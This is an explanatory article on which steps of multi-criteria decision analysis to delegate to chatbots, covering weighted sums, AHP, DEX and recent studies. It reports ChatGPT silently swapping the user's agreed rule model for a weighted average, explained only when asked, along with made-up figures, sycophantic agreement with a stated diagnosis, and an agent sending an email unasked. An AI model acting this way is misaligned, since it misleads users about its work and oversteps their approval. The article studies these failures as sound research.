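# Human oversight of AI-assisted multi-criteria decision making: which steps to delegate and which to keep

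## How a multi-criteria decision is made and what a chatbot adds

Multi-criteria decision making means choosing among options by judging each one on several explicit, often conflicting criteria and then combining the judgments. Buying a car is a common example, since the cheapest car is rarely the safest or the most comfortable. Governments and companies use the same methods for larger decisions, such as where to build a road or which bid to accept. The field developed within operations research, mostly since the 1970s, and now has many competing methods. All of them require judgment as well as data, because when no option is best on every criterion, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

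Applying such a method used to require a specialist or dedicated software that took time to learn. People now also ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT to propose criteria, find options, suggest weights, run the method and explain the result. Which of these jobs they can safely delegate depends on what each job involves and who normally does it.

### Roles and stages

The decision maker is the person or body whose preferences the decision should reflect. The analyst knows the method and guides the decision maker through it. Ersek Uyanık (2023) explains in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* that the two roles are kept apart because decision makers cannot be expected to understand what a model's parameters mean technically, and may well give arbitrary values if an analyst simply asks for them. A careful analyst instead asks concrete questions, such as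 whether the decision maker would take one option over another, and works out the parameters from the answers.

Public bodies divide the work further. In the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a commissioner owns the question, a practitioner runs the method and an independent reviewer checks the work. Subject-matter experts supply evidence on how well each option performs, and "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences. The guide allows one person to fill both roles, but they should keep their preferences to themselves while acting as an expert.

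The person working with the chatbot (the user) can give it several of these roles at once. A chatbot that leads the user through the steps of a method is a methodological guide and does the analyst's job. If it also looks up prices, it does the expert's job. If it proposes weights, it stands in for the decision maker, whose preferences it can only guess. The user may be the decision maker, the analyst or both. Often the user is an office manager working alone, with no one to ask who knows the method.

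The work itself falls into eight stages:

1. *Framing.* The decision maker settles what the decision is about, whom it affects and what is already fixed.
2. *Criteria.* The decision maker and the analyst write down what makes one option better than another, and how to measure it.
3. *Options.* Somebody draws up the list of candidates.
4. *Scores.* The analyst turns the evidence on each option into a number for each criterion, here from 0 for the worst option in the set to 100 for the best.
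5. *Weights.* The decision maker judges how much the criteria count against one another.
6. *Calculation.* The method combines scores and weights into a result.
7. *Sensitivity analysis.* The analyst changes the inputs that are uncertain or disputed and sees whether the ranking changes.
8. *Choice.* The decision maker accepts the result, rejects it or goes back to an earlier stage.

Real decisions return to earlier steps and don't strictly follow the order listed. In a public tender, for example, the buyer fixes criteria and weights before any bid exists. Settling the criteria before describing the options can still help. In mid-2025, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič took ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 through similar stages to choose an electric car to buy (*An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). Without a finished list of criteria and scales, the chatbots still collected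 data on cars, but much more arbitrarily.

Calculation and choice are separate stages because a model's result follows from the preferences the decision maker stated earlier, and the Government Analysis Function warns that a model rarely captures every nuance of a decision. A decision maker who dislikes the result may have found a mistake in the model or learned something about those preferences.

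### Three suppliers and a weighted sum

Suppose an office has to choose among three software suppliers. It compares them on yearly cost, days of training per employee, and an independent security rating, where higher is better. The table gives the data, with the score in brackets.

| Supplier | Yearly cost | Training days per employee | Security rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 euros (100) | 10 (0) | 4 (0) |
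| B | 84,000 euros (60) | 4.4 (70) | 6 (50) |
| C | 120,000 euros (0) | 2 (100) | 8 (100) |

A is the cheapest supplier, C is the best on the other two criteria, and B is between them on all three. So no supplier is dominated, meaning that no single rival is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The office could have dropped a dominated supplier without discussing weights.

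The scores come from one formula:

score = 100 × (value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)

The worst cost is 120,000 and the best is 60,000, so B's cost of 84,000 scores 100 × (84,000 − 120,000) ÷ (60,000 − 120,000) = 60. On training, B is 5.6 days better than the worst value and the best is 8 days better, so B scores 70. Its security rating is halfway between the worst and the best, so it scores 50.

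The most common way to combine such scores is the weighted sum. For an option a and n criteria,

V(a) = w₁·s₁(a) + w₂·s₂(a) + … + wₙ·sₙ(a)

where sᵢ(a) is the score of option a on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights of one third, A gets 33.3, B gets (60 + 70 + 50) ÷ 3 = 60, and C gets 66.7. C wins.

It wins by a small margin, and a sensitivity analysis shows how far the result depends on the weights. If the weight of cost varies while training and security share the rest equally, B's total stays at 60, because its cost score and the average of its other two scores are both 60. C is the best choice for offices that give cost a weight below 0.4, B for those between 0.4 and 0.6, and A for those above 0.6.

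This arithmetic depends on a few assumptions. One is that value rises in a straight line from worst to best, which means the office treats going from 10 training days to 6 as worth exactly as much as going from 6 to 2. Value often flattens out instead. In the example the Government Analysis Function uses, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The guide accepts a straight line as a default when only the two ends of the scale are defined, provided that the stakeholders understand it and agree.

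The weighted sum also requires that the trade-off between two criteria not depend on a third. If the office would pay a lot to save training days with a secure supplier but very little with an insecure one, the formula misrepresents its preferences. According to the guide, a practical sign of this problem is a stakeholder who answers "it depends" when asked for a preference, and the usual remedy is to redefine the criteria.

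Scores defined relative to the available options also change when those options change. If the office adds a fourth supplier that has a security rating of 1 and is no better than B on anything, B's security score rises from 50 to 71. With the weights left at one third each, B now beats C by 67.1 to 66.7, although nothing about B or C has changed. A weight only makes sense for a given range from worst to best, so the office would have to revisit its weights.

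The same guide recommends analysing cost separately instead of including it among the criteria, so that the result fits with other forms of public appraisal. With training and security counting equally, the office would then give C 100 points of benefit, B 60 and A none. It would still have to make the same trade-off, deciding whether the first 60 points are worth 24,000 euros a year and the next 40 another 36,000.

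### AHP: weights from pairwise comparisons

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas L. Saaty developed at the Wharton School between 1971 and 1975, derives weights from comparisons of two things at a time. The decision maker arranges the problem as a hierarchy, with the goal at the top, criteria below it and options at the bottom. For each pair of criteria, the decision maker then judges which is more important and how strongly, on a scale where 1 means equal, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more important. Comparing n criteria takes n(n − 1)/2 of these judgments. The decision maker can compare the options in the same way under each criterion.

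In *How To Make A Decision*, Saaty describes a hospital in Pennsylvania that had to choose a form of care for terminally ill patients. Its planners compared three kinds of benefit:

| | Patients | Institution | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Institution | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Society | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each number is how many times more important the row is than the column, and the lower half of the matrix holds the reciprocals of the upper half. AHP uses the principal eigenvector of this matrix as the weights. Multiplying the matrix by this vector scales every weight by the same factor, which is the largest eigenvalue, written λmax. Here the weights are 0.637 for patients, 0.258 for the institution and 0.105 for society.

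The planners' answers do not quite fit together. If benefits to patients count three times as much as benefits to the institution, and those count three times as much as benefits to society, then patients should count nine times as much as society. The planners said five. In a perfectly consistent matrix λmax equals n, the number of things compared, and any contradiction pushes it higher. This gives the consistency index:

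CI = (λmax − n) ÷ (n − 1)

To judge whether an index is large, AHP divides it by the average index of matrices filled in at random, the random index RI. The result is the consistency ratio:

CR = CI ÷ RI

R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, gives random indices of 0.58 for three elements, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five, each from a sample of 500 random matrices. A consistency ratio (CR) near 1 therefore means the judgments are about as contradictory as random ones. If the ratio is above the usual limit of 0.1, the decision maker should review the judgments. For the hospital, λmax is 3.039, CI is 0.019 and CR is 0.033, which is also below the stricter limit of about 0.05 that Thomas Saaty recommends for three elements.

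People often fail this test. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had pairs of law students, trained under an expert's guidance, write criteria and comparison matrices for legal questions. The researchers had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

Thomas Saaty points out that greater consistency does not imply greater accuracy. Somebody who calls every pair of criteria equally important gets a perfect consistency ratio of 0 and may not have thought about the question at all. Because the ratio only measures contradiction among the answers, it does not show whether they came from somebody else.

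### DEX: rules in place of numbers

A DEX (Decision EXpert) model describes criteria in words, such as "poor" or "good", and combines them with tables of if-then rules instead of numerical weights. The model is a tree, with basic attributes at the tips and a table wherever branches meet that gives the combined value. The method dates from the 1980s and joins decision analysis with ideas from expert systems, according to *Method DEX*, the documentation from Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, where most of the development took place.

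Bohanec (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Creating, Modifying and Interpreting Decision Tables*, works with a small table from a model for hiring staff. It combines a candidate's leadership skills (rows) and communication skills (columns) into a judgment of ability:

| Leadership | Communication: poor | Communication: average | Communication: good | Communication: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
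| Less | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Appropriate | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good |
| More | unacceptable | acceptable | good | good |

Each of the twelve cells is a rule. In the bottom right cell, for example, the rule is that if communication is excellent and leadership is "more", ability is good. The top row works as a veto, since no amount of communication skill makes up for too little leadership. In a weighted sum, strength on one criterion usually offsets weakness on another, so an analyst who wants a veto has to add a minimum requirement beforehand.

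A sound DEX table is complete and monotone. It is *complete* if it has exactly one rule for every combination of input values, here 4 × 3 = 12. It is *monotone* if a combination that is at least as good as another on every input always has an outcome that is at least as good. In a grid like this one, you can check monotonicity by reading each row from left to right and each column from top to bottom to make sure the outcome never gets worse. If the bottom right cell were "acceptable", the table would fail, because a candidate would get a worse outcome by improving from good to excellent communication. Monotonicity does not determine the order of two combinations when each is better on one input. For example, the decision maker can rank a good communicator with appropriate leadership and an average communicator with more leadership either way.

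Larger tables are harder to check by eye. Four inputs with four values each need 256 rules, which is why DEX models use narrow trees and why the method depends on software. Experts can also miss gaps. Bohanec and colleagues print a table in which ChatGPT combined a car's net price with its registration fee, and they describe it as complete. The table covers all sixteen combinations of the values it lists, but it has no row for prices above 35,000 euros, the fifth price band in the attribute tree that ChatGPT had proposed.

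Like a low consistency ratio, these properties concern form. When Bohanec asked two locally run models, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-r1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, to create the hiring table from scratch, both produced complete and monotone tables without being told to. The tables differed from each other and from the one he had started with. Which table is right depends on what the employer wants. *CritLens* (2026), which presents a visual tool for finding criteria in reviews, similarly criticizes research on automating decision models for tending to assume that whatever the language model builds is good enough to use directly. It treats the generated decision model as a draft for a person to correct.

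### Facts, value judgments and calculations

All these methods mix three kinds of content. A *fact* is a claim about the world that evidence could show to be wrong. A *value judgment* concerns what the decision maker wants, and on that the decision maker has the last word. A *calculation* follows from its inputs by a fixed rule, so that anyone who repeats it correctly gets the same result. The Government Analysis Function comes close to this division when it takes performance evidence from experts and preferences from stakeholders. In the supplier example it looks like this:

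| Statement | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| B costs 84,000 euros a year | Fact | B's written offer |
| Training time matters to us | Value judgment | The office |
| Each day of training saved is worth the same | Value judgment | The office |
| B scores 70 on training | Calculation | Redoing the sum |
| Each criterion has a weight of one third | Value judgment | The office |
| C has the highest total | Calculation | Redoing the sum |

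The division matters because each kind of content is prone to different errors. The decision maker can correct a wrong price by finding a better source, and a wrong total by using a spreadsheet. A wrong weight is harder to catch because it can only be compared with the decision maker's own view, which may still be forming. Sorting the content this way is also a first step towards deciding which steps to delegate.

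Many statements mix fact and judgment. "B is good on security" combines a fact (the rating is 6) with a judgment (6 counts as good). The Government Analysis Function finds the same weakness in direct rating, where people score the options on a criterion without first defining a scale, because the score mixes how well an option performs with how much people care about that performance. The cut-off points in DEX scales also contain judgments, which are easy to miss. For the electric car, DeepSeek proposed calling a price above 34,000 euros "high" and one below 30,000 "low". These cut-offs determine which cars count as expensive, and a buyer with less money would set them elsewhere.

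### What a chatbot changes

A chatbot gives people knowledge of the method when they have no specialist to ask. Bohanec and colleagues were somewhat surprised that every chatbot they consulted already knew DEX, which is far less known than AHP. They rate the structured list of criteria, produced in about a minute, as the models' most important single contribution, one that can save days or even weeks. But a chatbot delivers facts, values and calculations in the same confident tone. DeepSeek's criteria for the car include the charging plug that is standard in Europe (a fact), the advice to aim for a range of at least 300 km (a value judgment), and the remark that all-wheel drive is better for Slovenia's varied weather (some of each). When an expert supplies the facts and the decision maker supplies the preferences, everyone can tell them apart by who is speaking. A chatbot removes that cue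 by supplying both, and its preferences are, as Bohanec and colleagues note, generalised from the many sources in its training data. Wrong calculations can also go unnoticed when they are delivered in that tone. The two models that Bohanec tested correctly explained how to derive weights from the hiring table by regression, then made up figures of about 57 to 43 and 56 to 44, where the right answer was 51 to 49. Those were small or mid-sized models from 2025, and current ones are much better at arithmetic. But even when the calculation is correct, the office may not realise that the chatbot chose the equal weights.

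## Deciding which steps to hand over

A decision maker can hand over some steps and keep others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each type can have its own level of automation on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 7 it acts first and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. For example, an office that lets a chatbot collect supplier prices unsupervised, but asks it only to suggest a supplier, combines a high level for acquiring information with level 4 for selecting a decision.

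Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation mainly by its effect on human performance, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An office manager who no longer compares the suppliers has to check a comparison instead, which takes a different skill. But the framework doesn't treat preferences separately. An office manager choosing software has to decide how much ten days of training matters, whereas an air traffic controller doesn't have to decide whether collisions are bad.

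### Four questions about each step

For a decision with several criteria, four questions settle most cases:

1. Is the answer a fact, a value judgment or a calculation?
2. Can somebody check the answer with less effort than it takes to produce it?
3. What does an undetected error cost?
4. Does somebody have to answer for it?

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind discuss handing tasks to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in their conceptual paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They list subjectivity, verifiability, criticality and reversibility among the task features that should shape how people delegate. When a task is highly subjective, they expect a human to specify the values and give feedback over several rounds. When a result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof, the person delegating doesn't need to trust whoever produced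 it.

Some parts of a decision are much easier to check than others. A user can check prices and totals quickly, but not weights. In a list of criteria, the user can easily strike out an irrelevant item, but can notice a missing one only by thinking of it independently.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. In their model, checking pays when

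(1 − pₐ) × φ × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] > C_v

Here 1 − pₐ is the chance that the AI gets the task wrong, and φ is the chance that the check catches the error. The benefit of success is b, the loss from failure is ℓ, and p_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it. C_w is the cost of redoing the task, and C_v is the cost of the check.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI that is right 65% of the time, a worker who is right 75% of the time, a benefit of 8 and a loss of 6. If doing the task takes the worker 3 units of effort, the worker nets 1.5 by doing it alone and 3.1 by accepting the AI's answer unchecked. The employer has more at stake (a benefit of 14 and a loss of 12) and bears only 30% of the worker's effort, so its return falls from 6.6 to 4.9 when the worker accepts the AI's answer unchecked. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will still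 delegate without checking, because checking isn't worth the effort. If the worker is good at spotting errors, checking leaves both better off, with the worker netting about 3.9 and the employer 8.4. The numbers are invented, but the conflict is realistic, since an employee can have sensible reasons to skip a check even when that leaves the employer worse off.

The model also assumes that a right answer exists and that a careful worker can recognise it. These assumptions hold for prices and totals but not for the weight given to cost, because the office must know what it wants before it can tell whether the chatbot's weight is wrong.

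The harm from an undetected error depends partly on whether anyone can still undo it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send emails. In one task, a small multi-criteria decision, the agent compared three internship offers on salary, commute, remote work and projects. The students trusted the agent most on this task (3.95 out of 5) and felt little need for it to ask before acting (2.50). For an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most found the email itself adequate or good.

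The students had good reason to worry about the email, since nobody could unsend it. But the result also suggests that people are most relaxed about receiving a recommendation, because they can always reject it. In this study, the task stated the student's priorities in advance, but a recommendation looks just as harmless when a chatbot chooses the priorities itself. The sample was small, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study cannot isolate irreversibility as the cause.

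The last question is who is responsible. Huang and colleagues say that people can delegate the execution of a task but remain responsible for it. If a rejected supplier asks why security counted for so little, somebody at the office has to give a reason, and a chatbot's suggestion is a poor one. For some decisions, the law also specifies who is accountable.

Applied to the office choosing among three software suppliers, the questions give results like these:

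| Item | Kind | How to check it | If an error goes unnoticed | Hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's yearly price | Fact | Open B's written offer | The wrong supplier may win | Yes, then check |
| List of criteria | Mostly value judgment | Easy for surplus items, hard for missing ones | The analysis ignores something that matters | As a draft |
| Weight of cost | Value judgment | The office works out its own view | The result follows somebody else's priorities | No, apart from suggestions |
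| Weighted totals | Calculation | Spreadsheet | The ranking may be wrong | Yes, then check |
| Email rejecting A and C | Action | Read it before it goes out | The office cannot take it back | As a draft |

### Two reasons for keeping a step

People give two quite different reasons for not delegating something to a chatbot: the model does it badly, or the answer has to be the user's own.

The first reason for keeping this step, that chatbots contradict themselves, weakens as models improve. Svoboda and Lande (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, report that GPT-3.5 failed to build correct comparison matrices for AHP, whereas GPT-4 built them with only occasional lapses. In *Doc2AHP*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a single model for the matrices directly and found an average consistency ratio of 0.17 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 0.14 with the 70-billion-parameter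 version and 0.04 with GPT-5.2. The share of matrices within the usual limit of 0.1 rose from 71% to 89%. For anyone who kept this step in 2023 because of such contradictions, it is worth testing again.

Better models do not remove the second reason. A model can fill in a perfectly consistent matrix without any information about whether this office would pay another 36,000 euros a year for C's extra security and shorter training. A procurement manager interviewed for *CritLens* gave the example of a single batch of printers, where colour accuracy matters most if they are for a design team and fast double-sided printing matters most if they are for the finance department. General knowledge about printers is not enough to work out which department they are for.

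A chatbot that remembers a user's past choices might predict the user's weights quite accurately, perhaps more accurately than the user could state them. Such a prediction is a useful draft, but the user still has to agree to it, because preferences also change while people look at the options. *CritLens* describes a buyer who realises that compatibility is essential only when they read that a printer driver broke after a system update. Weights that the user agrees to can be the user's own even if the chatbot suggested them first.

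How much this matters depends on the stakes. Someone choosing a film loses very little by leaving the values to the chatbot, but a public body spending other people's money has much less freedom to do so.

It helps to write down which of the two reasons applies to each step the office keeps, since a new model is a reason to retest only the steps it kept because of the model's mistakes. Test results are irrelevant if the office kept a step because the preferences are its own. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, proposes a register of what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy, why, and how well it has gone. It also warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more, and recommends making it routine to take a task back.

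### A car purchase in eight stages

The most detailed test of a whole decision process is the electric car study by Bohanec and colleagues, who used the DEX method. They played an ordinary buyer in Slovenia with up to 35,000 euros to spend and took ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 through eight stages in parallel sessions on June 6, 2025. Their wider comments draw on about six months of other sessions, some with students in classrooms.

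*Acquiring criteria.* Both chatbots produced long, structured lists. DeepSeek's had eight groups of criteria, from range and battery to resale value, and ChatGPT's included units of measurement. The buyer still had to check that each criterion was relevant and correct.

To define attributes, the chatbots had to turn the criteria into variables with verbal scales running from bad to good. In early sessions they didn't follow all the conventions of DEX, but after a few corrections they mostly did.

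ChatGPT arranged the attributes into a proper tree without further instructions. DeepSeek first had to be told to keep the branches narrow, and its tree was somewhat weaker. Bohanec and colleagues rate both trees as comparable to the work of the best university students.

When formulating the rules, the chatbots could write valid tables, but the preferences in them were generic. A buyer could correct these preferences with instructions such as "increase the importance of" some attribute, as long as the buyer kept checking the result. ChatGPT's tree needed 20 tables, too many to track reliably in a chat session.

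The chatbots did very well at finding options. They searched dealers' and manufacturers' sites and found real cars and prices, such as an MG 4 at 31,490 euros, or 24,290 after the subsidy. Some of their data was out of date even though newer sources existed, so it helped to ask for recent figures.

*Evaluating them.* ChatGPT rated four of the five cars "good" and the Fiat 500e "adequate", with short reasons for each rating.

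*Explaining the result.* The process failed at this step. When asked how it had evaluated the cars, ChatGPT replied that it had used three rule tables and combined everything above them with "simple equal weights" of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which aren't equal. More importantly, the buyer had agreed to a model that combined ratings by rules, and ChatGPT had replaced most of it with a weighted average without mentioning this until asked.

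The switch can change the decision. ChatGPT coded "excellent" as 4, "good" as 3, "adequate" as 2 and "poor" as 1, then rounded the weighted average. A car that is excellent on cost and capability but poor on responsibility, the branch that covers safety and sustainability, scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, which rounds to "good". If a buyer's rules excluded any car rated poor on responsibility, the buyer would get a recommendation that breaks those rules, and the result would not show it.

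In another session, ChatGPT displayed a weighted sum of six terms and gave the total as 3.15, but the correct total is 3.2. If those scores also ran from 1 to 4, the error equals about 1.7 points on a 0–100 scale, enough to reverse a close ranking.

When asked, as part of analysing the options, what would make the Fiat "good", ChatGPT answered that it would need a longer body, a tow rating and faster charging. Bohanec and colleagues found the answer correct and informative, except that ChatGPT had again used a method other than DEX.

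The chatbots did well on most stages taken one at a time and badly on the process as a whole. Attributes, scales, rules and even the method could change from one prompt to the next, so the user had to keep checking what should already have been settled. Bohanec and colleagues turn this experience into recommendations:

| Task | Use a chatbot? | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and ideas | Highly recommended | Collect criteria, list options, explore scales |
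| Structuring the model | With caution | Let it propose a structure, then verify and justify it |
| Eliciting preferences | Not recommended | Brainstorm at most, and use specialised software |
| Defining the options | Recommended | Only once the model exists |
| Running and analysing the model | Not recommended | Use specialised software |
| Explaining and reporting | For drafting | Let it draft explanations, summaries and reports |

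They also propose a hybrid workflow. The chatbot develops the criteria, scales and tree, and the user then moves the structure into DEXiWin, a program for building DEX models, to write the rules and evaluate the options. The advantage is that a rule in DEXiWin stays the same until somebody changes it. The chatbots couldn't write DEXiWin's file format, even when given an example file. They succeeded when given a formal description of the required file structure, and a script converted their output.

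The evidence behind the recommendations is thin. Bohanec and colleagues assessed the answers subjectively, as experienced decision analysts, and didn't score them against a standard. The car purchase was hypothetical. The two sessions used similar but not identical prompts, and nobody repeated them systematically to see how much the answers varied. Bohanec also wrote the DEXiWin manual, which may help explain why the study favours specialised software, though the errors it documents are real.

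Improvements in AI will also affect the two "not recommended" rows differently. The advice against running the decision model in a chatbot rests on mistakes that chatbots made in mid-2025. Even then, the tools may have mattered as much as the language model. More than a year earlier, Svoboda and Lande had GPT-4 do its AHP calculations by running code, and found the results correct. The advice on preferences also rests partly on chatbots' mistakes, since they lost track of the tables, but it rests mainly on the principle that the rules should express what this buyer wants, which holds for any language model.

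### Assistant, guide or replacement

Researchers disagree about how much of the process a chatbot should take over. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models that supported human decisions, and found 17 distinct roles. In some roles the human keeps most of the control, such as when the model only prepares data. In others the model delivers the verdict, such as when it acts as a judge or plays an expert. For multi-criteria decisions, the roles reduce to three positions.

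Bohanec and colleagues want the chatbot to be an *assistant* that supplies ideas and data while a person and a dedicated program handle the method. This uses chatbots for what they do best and keeps the model stable, but it assumes that the user knows the method or has time to learn it. The office manager working alone has neither the knowledge nor the time. Bohanec and colleagues accept that a chatbot is the better option for everyday choices, such as a new phone, where an approximate answer will do.

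A *guide* leads the user through the method and leaves the judgments to people. In early 2024, Svoboda and Lande built one called "AHP Guide", a customised version of ChatGPT. They gave it one of Saaty's papers and instructed it to help users set up the hierarchy, consult outside experts and include the experts' judgments in the calculation. This addresses the shortage of analysts without altering anyone's preferences.

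A chatbot used as a guide still influences the outcome. Svoboda and Lande asked AHP Guide how many levels of criteria to use and adopted its answer of two. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a model's tendency to please can make it less likely to challenge a request. In the studies that Chappidi and colleagues reviewed, people who worked with a model that broke a decision into steps reported better-informed decisions, but often also more mental effort and less satisfaction. Only two of the 113 papers in their review used a model that supported people's reasoning while withholding a verdict.

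The third position is *replacement* of the human expert, which Svoboda and Lande adopted in the same experiment. AHP Guide told them to consult experts, and they used seven GPT-4 personas, such as "Dr. Ava Chen", a cybersecurity strategist. The task was to protect a company's data centre from social engineering, meaning attacks that trick employees into giving access. The personas proposed 49 criteria and voted to reduce them to seven. They then did the same for sub-criteria and security measures, and filled in more than 200 comparison matrices. Employee training received the highest priority, 0.277.

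The arguments for replacing human experts with AI are cost and consistency. Svoboda and Lande estimate that their AI analysis cost about $4, compared with $700 for seven human experts working two hours each. The consistency ratio for the main criteria was 0.016, far below the limit. People are much less consistent. Han and colleagues, for example, had to discard most of the matrices that law students produced.

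The weights look odd, however. The personas gave the largest, 0.264, to service level agreements, the terms that a provider promises to meet, such as response times. They gave only 0.120 to awareness of social engineering, although social engineering was the threat being studied. Svoboda and Lande describe the weights as reasonably balanced, and they support the final ranking by noting that it agrees with the general view among experts that training works best. A company's security officer might well have objected to the weights, but the experiment didn't include one.

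The personas also answered two kinds of question that have the same format in AHP. One kind is largely factual, such as whether training or an intrusion detection system does more to improve incident reporting, and a well-informed model can help with it. The other kind, such as how much incident reporting matters to this company, is for the company to answer. Svoboda and Lande say that virtual experts need internal information when a decision depends on it, but access to internal documents doesn't settle what the company's priorities should be.

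Wu and colleagues go further with Doc2AHP (January 2026), which builds the whole decision model from a pile of documents. The user supplies a goal and may limit the size of the hierarchy. The system then works as follows:

1. It splits the documents into paragraphs and groups those with similar meaning into a tree of clusters.
2. A language model names each cluster as a criterion, and a further check removes criteria that don't fit the one above them.
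3. Several "expert" agents fill in comparison matrices, and the system averages their answers.
4. A "leader" agent adds demands, for example that safety must count at least three times as much as cost.
5. The system finds the weights that best fit the average while meeting those demands.
6. A language model scores the options, and a weighted sum ranks them.

For the fifth step, let āᵢⱼ be the agents' average judgment of how many times more important criterion i is than criterion j. The system chooses weights that minimise

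Σ (ln āᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ ÷ wⱼ))², subject to wᵢ ≥ β × wⱼ for each of the leader's demands

In the safety example, β is 3, which means that safety must count three times as much as cost. The procedure guarantees an orderly set of weights, and every matrix passed the consistency limit, even with the smallest Llama model. But the ratio is a value judgment, and here an agent chooses it before the procedure applies it to the weights.

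Wu and colleagues tested Doc2AHP with GPT-5.2 on six goals, such as finding the best family hotel, each with 20 candidates of known quality from review datasets. They scored the top of each ranking with a measure that equals 1 for the ideal order. Doc2AHP beat two other automated methods on five of the six goals, but only by about 0.02 each time. On the family hotel goal, it scored 0.974 in the main comparison and 0.993 in a later experiment, so two runs of the same method can differ by about as much as two different methods do.

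The benchmark also shows where replacing the decision maker makes sense. If the aim is to predict which hotels are good in general, the answer doesn't depend on one user's preferences, so a system can get it right without consulting anybody. But the best hotel for a family that needs a ground-floor room and hates buffets depends on that family's needs and tastes.

The four researchers behind Doc2AHP seem to have moved in this direction. Five months later they published *CritLens*, in which users correct the automatically built model by adding criteria and adjusting weights. In its tests, only 57.3% of the matrices generated by a language model were consistent enough, and in the case studies the initial criteria covered less than 60% of the review text. CritLens also stores scores separately from weights, so users can change their priorities without collecting the evidence again. Others continue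 to automate. In September 2026, Han and colleagues presented a system with separate agents for criteria, weights and the decision, and argued that this division makes the intermediate reasoning transparent. It does let users see the weights, but this is useful only if they look at them and can change them.

For someone without an analyst, the guide is the best of the three positions, as long as it asks for the user's preferences and doesn't fill them in. The experiment with AHP Guide shows that the chatbot can easily do both, since it can always produce an answer when the user doesn't have one.

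### The role changes the answer

The role that users give a chatbot also affects its factual accuracy. Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 100 difficult radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung. They gave GPT-4o the same reports with different instructions, such as to predict the diagnosis, to judge another model's prediction or to give a second opinion on a doctor's. Accuracy ranged from 87%, when GPT-4o judged a negative prediction from another model, to 95%, when it judged a positive one.

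On six of the 100 reports, GPT-4o in the second-opinion role agreed with the doctor whichever diagnosis the prompt attributed to the doctor. An office that tells a chatbot "we're leaning towards supplier C" before asking for an independent comparison likewise risks having its preference repeated back. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the test used one set of prompts and no human participants, so the size of the effect may be different today. Even if the effect is now small, leaving one's own favourite out of the question has no downside.

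The researchers also asked GPT-4o to explain predictions that another model had supposedly made. For one report, it cited a small defect in an artery as a sign of a clot when the prediction was positive, and as possibly too slight for a diagnosis when the prediction was negative. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a user who asks a chatbot to justify its ranking may get a convincing answer whether or not the ranking is right. Redoing the sum or reading the supplier's offer is a better check.

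## Setting the objectives and criteria

This stage shapes the rest of the decision more than any other stage does. If an office choosing a supplier doesn't list "we can take our data with us when we leave" as a criterion, it won't ask the suppliers about it or score them on it. In the weighted sum, a missing criterion has a weight of zero. A sensitivity analysis won't reveal the gap, because it only changes the weights of the criteria already on the list.

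An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve, such as keeping costs down. A criterion is a measurable version of an objective, such as cost in euros per year, used to compare options.

### How many of their own objectives people miss

Only the decision maker knows what they want, but people are surprisingly bad at writing it down, so a chatbot may be able to help. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments with business students on real decisions, either their past choice of business school or their current choice of summer internship. The students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered, and marked the ones they had already written down in some form.

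| Average per person | School, 62 students | School, 70 executive students | Internship, 28 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already named unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three experiments, people named fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant. Many of the missing ones were important. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. 35% had failed to name the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Extra time didn't solve the problem. The internship group had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but still missed objectives they rated at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had named.

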